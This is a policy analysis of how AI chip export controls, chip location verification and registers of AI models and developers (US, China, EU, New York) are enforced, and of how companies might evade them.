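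To comply, data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. A data centre needs a file showing each customer's ultimate parent and how much computing power the customer can use, and must update it when a customer changes owners or rents more chips. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies. A data centre that relies on this exemption should also record what the chips are doing, because chips used to rank videos can later be used to train a model.

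The rule adds a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if they report regularly. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption lets American cloud companies ship without waiting for permission, but BIS would mostly learn of a problem from reports after the chips had arrived.

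Shell companies could weaken the rule because it depends heavily on where a customer's ultimate parent is. For example, a data centre might rent chips to a new company in Singapore whose registered owner is a local lawyer acting for a Chinese firm. If the data centre copies the owner's name from the official company register, its file will be complete but will wrongly list the lawyer instead of the Chinese firm.

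A data centre that sells computing power to three resellers may not know that two of them serve Chinese AI companies. The rule covers indirect access, but whether a licence is required depends on what the data centre knows. Under US export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and a company can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. Prosecutors would still need evidence of what the company had noticed. Payments from a Chinese bank, or support requests from a known developer's engineers, would be much more persuasive than the address on an invoice.

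The 2024 proposal would have helped here by requiring resellers to identify their customers. BIS could now make this a condition of licences, and require a reseller to hand over its customer list on request. Honest resellers would worry about giving their customers' names to a rival, so the list could go to BIS or an outside auditor instead of the data centre. BIS can't compel a small foreign reseller as easily as an American company, but it can cut off the supply of chips to a data centre that keeps doing business with one.

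Morrison Foerster also thinks companies could contest some of what the rule says about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies were using before November. If BIS tries to punish those arrangements, companies can cite BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014.

### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. As introduced, the bill would also require exporters to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with.

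One method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer in five milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to answer.

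A fast response is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that nobody has extracted its key. A slow response shows little, because network congestion could also cause it. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or in storage. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and 2% don't respond in a given month, officials have 200 chips to ask about. The law could require the owner to explain each missing chip and produce it for inspection. Otherwise officials couldn't tell whether a missing chip had been moved to China or was just out of use.

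A location check would have been useful in the case prosecutors describe. The dummy servers could not have responded at all, and the real ones could not have responded from China quickly enough to appear to be in Southeast Asia. A location check would not prevent remote access, however, because a chip in Malaysia would pass even if its user were in Beijing.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips' condition and keep an inventory of them. It can also estimate the chips' location from the delay in contacting Nvidia's servers. The company says the software can't control the chips remotely. The software can help an honest operator find a stolen chip, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

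Nvidia has opposed compulsory controls built into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit hidden access or a remote off switch. That is a good argument against an off switch, which an attacker could use to shut down a hospital or a bank. A location check carries less risk because the chip only has to respond to a query, though any new outside connection is a possible way in. Some military and research sites keep their computers off the internet, so their chips would have to be checked in person.

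Nvidia or the US government could learn from regular location checks how many chips a customer has and when it moves them. The system could limit this privacy risk by confirming only that a chip is in the licensed country, and by letting customers inspect the software.

The effect of location checks on sales is harder to judge. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and cited American calls for location tracking. Buyers elsewhere might prefer a supplier that doesn't monitor its products, if they can find one with comparable chips. BIS could test how strongly buyers object by first making location checks a condition of licences for the five countries it has singled out, where buyers already face more scrutiny.

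## Registers of models and developers

A register records which company is responsible for a model or system and what the company declared about it on a given date. A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is responsible for the model running on it. If the law requires every system of a certain kind to be registered, an inspector who finds an unregistered one in use has proved a breach without testing the system or reading its logs. Proving that an entry is false takes a little more work, because the inspector needs a fact that contradicts it.

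Suppose a bank rejects loan applicants because of scores from a program it bought, and the scores turn out to be worthless for freelancers. The bank blames the vendor, which replies that it sold the program for marketing, not lending. That defense fails if the vendor's own dated register entry gives the program's purpose as credit scoring. The entry can't show how the program treated any particular applicant, so the applicant would still need the logs.

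### A register that customers help to enforce

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments register every generative model above a threshold of size and capability, set slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Developers would report confidentially to the register how large each model was, how they had trained it and on what data, and what they knew it could do. They would keep the model and the data files. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register.

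The proposal would also make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, and this ban is the main way it would expose developers that don't register. Officials can't find hidden developers from a list of those that registered, but a hospital buying a chatbot can ask the seller for proof of registration. A developer that skipped the register would have to deceive its customers as well as the government. The ban would also have some effect on foreign developers, because a government that can't fine them can fine their local customers.

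Hadfield and colleagues expected nearly all the developers that registered to be harmless, and argued that the register would help reveal those that tried to avoid it. Finding them depends on someone noticing the unregistered model, and a developer that keeps a powerful model for its own use has no customers who might ask about it.

A developer that made an inadequate or deceptive disclosure would at least lose its registration, and nobody could then lawfully use the model. The proposal treats registration as a lighter step that could come before licensing, but an official who can deregister a model because a form is "inadequate" has much of a licensing authority's power. Giving developers a right to correct the form first would limit that power.

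Hadfield later worked on a more detailed version, *AI Model Registries* (2024), with McKernon, Glasser and colleagues. It would require developers to report a model before releasing it to the public, so a model that was never released would apparently never be registered. OpenAI said an unreleased model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The register would include such models if developers had to report them when staff first used them internally.

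### China's filings

China has required companies to file algorithms since March 2022. The first rules cover recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose short videos, rank search results or suggest products. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that a provider has to file and carry out a security assessment if its service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", which roughly means that it could influence what large numbers of people think or do. In January 2023 China extended filing to software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people, and to the companies that supply the technology behind such services.

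Under China's 2022 algorithm rules, a provider must file within ten working days of starting a service, submitting its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment of the algorithm, and a text for publication. The authorities publish the text and issue a number, which the provider must display with a link to the entry. The self-assessment stays confidential. A provider that fails to file gets a warning first, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) if it refuses to comply or the case is serious. The filing is a record rather than a licence, because the service can already be running when the provider files.

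Generative AI services for the public go through a stricter procedure, which officials also call filing. The company gives its local cyberspace office details of its training data, safety measures and own test results. Officials test the model, and the national regulator then decides whether to add it to the list. In practice the company waits for that decision before launching the service publicly, so the procedure amounts to prior approval. Much of the testing covers political content, and the rest covers matters such as discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights.

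An app that merely calls a model already on the list needs only a simpler registration with the local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the totals up to 31 October.

| | Filed generative AI services | Registered apps and functions |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| Added in January and February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| Added in September and October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
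| Total on 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and those for January and February come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

An app must prominently show the name of the model it uses, along with a filing number or the app's registration number. A user who sees no number, or one that doesn't match the published list, has found a likely breach in a minute or two. A job seeker in New York could spend half an hour on an employer's website, find no bias audit, and still not know whether the employer broke the law, because the employer may have decided that the law doesn't cover its hiring software. This problem is known as null compliance.

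App stores make the numbers much more effective. Under the 2023 rules on generated content, a store must check that an app has completed its assessment and filing, and must refuse, suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules. Removal would cost most apps far more than 100,000 yuan. In August 2023, two weeks before the generative AI rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 apps similar to ChatGPT from its Chinese store.

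An operator could still display the filing number of a model it doesn't use. If its app shows the number and name of a well-known Chinese model but sends users' questions to a foreign one, both will match the list. The developer of the Chinese model could expose this by checking whether the operator has an account and how much traffic it sends.

China looks for unfiled services without waiting for complaints. In June 2025 the regulator reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI apps, mini-programs and agents in the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI. The campaign targeted unfiled products but also others, such as tools for faking people's faces and voices, so the total doesn't show how many operators the authorities penalised for not filing. Another government could copy the displayed filing numbers and the app-store checks without the political tests, but an entry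 on its list would then show only that someone had filed.

### Europe's database and the systems that claim to be exempt

Article 49 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to register most high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and education, in an EU database before they sell them or put them into service. Public authorities must also register their own use of such systems. Under Article 71, the Commission runs the database and keeps most of it public. An entry gives the provider's name, the product's trade name and purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is on sale, and whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and national authorities can read. Registration is expected to start at the same time as the other high-risk duties, which the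 EU has postponed to December 2027.

Under Article 6, a system in one of these areas is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only improves work that a person has already finished. A program that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. A program that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt, but the 2024 version of the Act required a provider that claimed the exemption to register the system anyway, name the condition it relied on and summarise its reasons.

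In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop that requirement. Providers would still have had to write down their assessment and show it to an authority on request. The proposal would have saved work on low-risk systems, which is a fair argument for it if providers have classified them correctly. Europe's data-protection supervisors advised against it in January 2026, warning that it would encourage providers to claim the exemption without good grounds.

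Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed in May 2026 to keep the registration but shorten the form. Parliament approved the wider package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The final law makes violations considerably easier to detect. Under the Commission's proposal, a hiring program missing from the database could have been either exempt or illegal. An authority could have demanded the provider's written assessment, but only after working out which providers to ask. Under the final law, a program that falls within a listed area must be in the database whether or not it is exempt, so its absence is a breach. The provider can still argue that the program falls outside the area, for example because it only books interview rooms.

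The entries reduce the work of finding wrong claims. In an invented example, companies sell 5,000 recruitment programs that aren't registered as high-risk, 300 of them rely on the exemption, and 60 of those do so wrongly. An authority that has a list of the 300 and checks 50 at random would find about ten wrong claims. Without the list, it would have to draw its 50 from all 5,000 and would find fewer than one on average. Each entry also gives the authority a signed reason that it can test, and the Act expressly lets authorities use the database to choose what to check.

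A provider with a weak claim to an exemption might prefer not to register. The Act as adopted in 2024 sets a maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million for failing to register a high-risk system. This fine doesn't cover the duty to register exempt systems, so each member state appears to be free to set its own penalty for breaching that duty. If a country sets the penalty at a few thousand euros, the provider can save money by staying out of the database and hoping nobody asks about its system.

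### New York's portal

New York's RAISE Act sets up a register of developers rather than models. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services opened the registration portal on 10 November. Large frontier developers have until 1 January to register. The same office will receive incident reports under the law.

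Like California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a large frontier developer as one with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue total includes affiliated companies, so a developer can't fall below the limit by moving its sales into a subsidiary.

The contents of the filing are in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A developer must state:

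- its identity and every name under which it does business
- its main address and the address of each office in New York
- its larger owners
- three people whom officials can contact

A private company has to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the past five years, but a publicly traded company only has to name owners of 50% or more. Many public companies have no such owner, so a developer that had to name a dozen owners while private may be able to name none after going public.

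The required contents don't include the developer's models, though the office can ask for more information on the form. The law separately requires developers to publish a report on their own websites when they release a new frontier model. An investigator in 2029 might therefore learn from the register who owned a company and whom to call, but have to rely on the company's own website to find out which models it offered in 2027.

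A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, can be fined $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to have to file. The attorney general may be able to seek more. She can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first failure to "publish or transmit a compliant document" and $3 million for each later violation. Such documents seem to include the disclosure statement. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that her office announced a dedicated unit in November to lead this work.

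The daily fine applies to anyone who develops or runs a "large frontier model" without a current filing, but the Act doesn't define that term. It defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably read the term as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, though a company facing a fine would have good reason to argue for a narrower reading.

The law forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing. Unlike a licensing law, it gives the office no safety test to apply and no stated power to reject a complete statement, so a developer that files and pays its share of the office's costs can keep operating.

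The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Few companies have trained such large models, and most of those are well known, so a journalist could quickly check the list for missing names. Enforcement is harder against foreign developers. Eden (2026) argued in *New York's RAISE Act*, before the final amendments, that the attorney general has no practical way to compel a Chinese developer without a US presence to comply, hand over records or pay a penalty. Such a developer's absence from the list would be obvious, but New Yorkers could keep using its model because the state did not adopt the ban on unregistered models that Hadfield and colleagues proposed.

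### Entries missing from governments' own lists

Several governments have asked their own departments to list the algorithms they use, and these lists are the best evidence of how complete a register is likely to be.

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they had, and they reported 433 systems. Only 5% of those, about 22, were in the public algorithm register. Some of the systems were still experiments, and no law yet required registration, so most of the omissions were not breaches.

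Britain made its register of algorithmic tools mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. In November, *The Guardian* reported that no department had added an entry since the register became mandatory. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, most added in the weeks after the newspaper's story. Departments evidently had tools to declare and could declare them quickly once somebody drew attention to the missing entries.

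US federal agencies reported more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. But only five of the 20 inventories were comprehensive. The other 15 had missing or inaccurate data, and some included uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI.

These departments had no profits to protect. A central authority had told them to file, and they mostly risked embarrassment if they didn't. The Dutch figure of 5% suggests that a register with no penalty and no outside check will be mostly empty, even when few people have a motive to cheat. It is not a forecast for New York, where private developers have more to hide but also face fines.

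In the Dutch case, the auditors found the gap by making a second list and comparing it with the first. A regulator can do this on a small scale to estimate how many entries are missing. Suppose a register contains 40 systems. Inspectors independently find 50 systems, for instance from software contracts, and only ten of them are on the register. The register therefore covers about a fifth of all systems, so the true total is roughly 40 / 0.2 = 200, and about 160 are missing. This estimate is likely to be too low, because a large, well-known system is more likely than an obscure one to be on both lists.

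### Old entries, new names and copied models

An entry can become false when the company changes and nobody updates the register. New York developers must renew their statements every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the information changes materially. A developer that forgets an update could leave the wrong owner on file for most of two years. Making entries expire unless the company confirms them each year would help, since an expired entry is as easy to notice as a missing one. The register also has to keep old versions with their dates, because a court in 2030 may need to know what the company declared in 2027. The New York statute has no rule about keeping superseded statements.

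Names don't reliably identify models, because a company can sell one model under several names or keep the same name after replacing the model. A register could include a hash of each version's weights. Matching hashes would show that two files are identical, but even a trivial change to a file could produce a different hash.

New York requires a new public report only for a new model or a "substantially modified" version, and each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. A developer that sets a high threshold could make many small changes without having to publish a new report.

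Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models. A register of developers still works when a company renames its products, because the company stays on the list. It is less useful after an accident, when investigators need to know which version was running. A register could combine the two approaches by giving each developer one entry with a dated list of its model versions, including minor ones. A company that updated its model every week would add 52 lines a year, which its release software could write automatically.

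Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to track because a company can copy one, rename it and offer it to the public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. If 500 companies host the same model, the New York list will name at most its original developer. China's second list fills part of this gap, since an app that calls a filed model must also register and identify the model.

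A law could require anyone who offers a copied model to the public to display the original's register number, and to file a short notice if they have modified it. This would be a nuisance for small hosts and researchers, so the requirement might apply only to paid services or those with many users. Copies run in private would go undetected, but if investigators later seized one, its hash could show whether it was an exact copy of a registered version.

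Developers also decide for themselves whether they have to register. Outsiders cannot tell a New York developer with revenue of $490 million from one with $510 million that has ignored the law. The yearly form suggested for New York employers would also work here if every company that has trained a frontier model had to file one stating its revenue. Company accounts would provide a check on that figure. This would probably add dozens of filings at most, because very few companies can pay for 10^26 operations.
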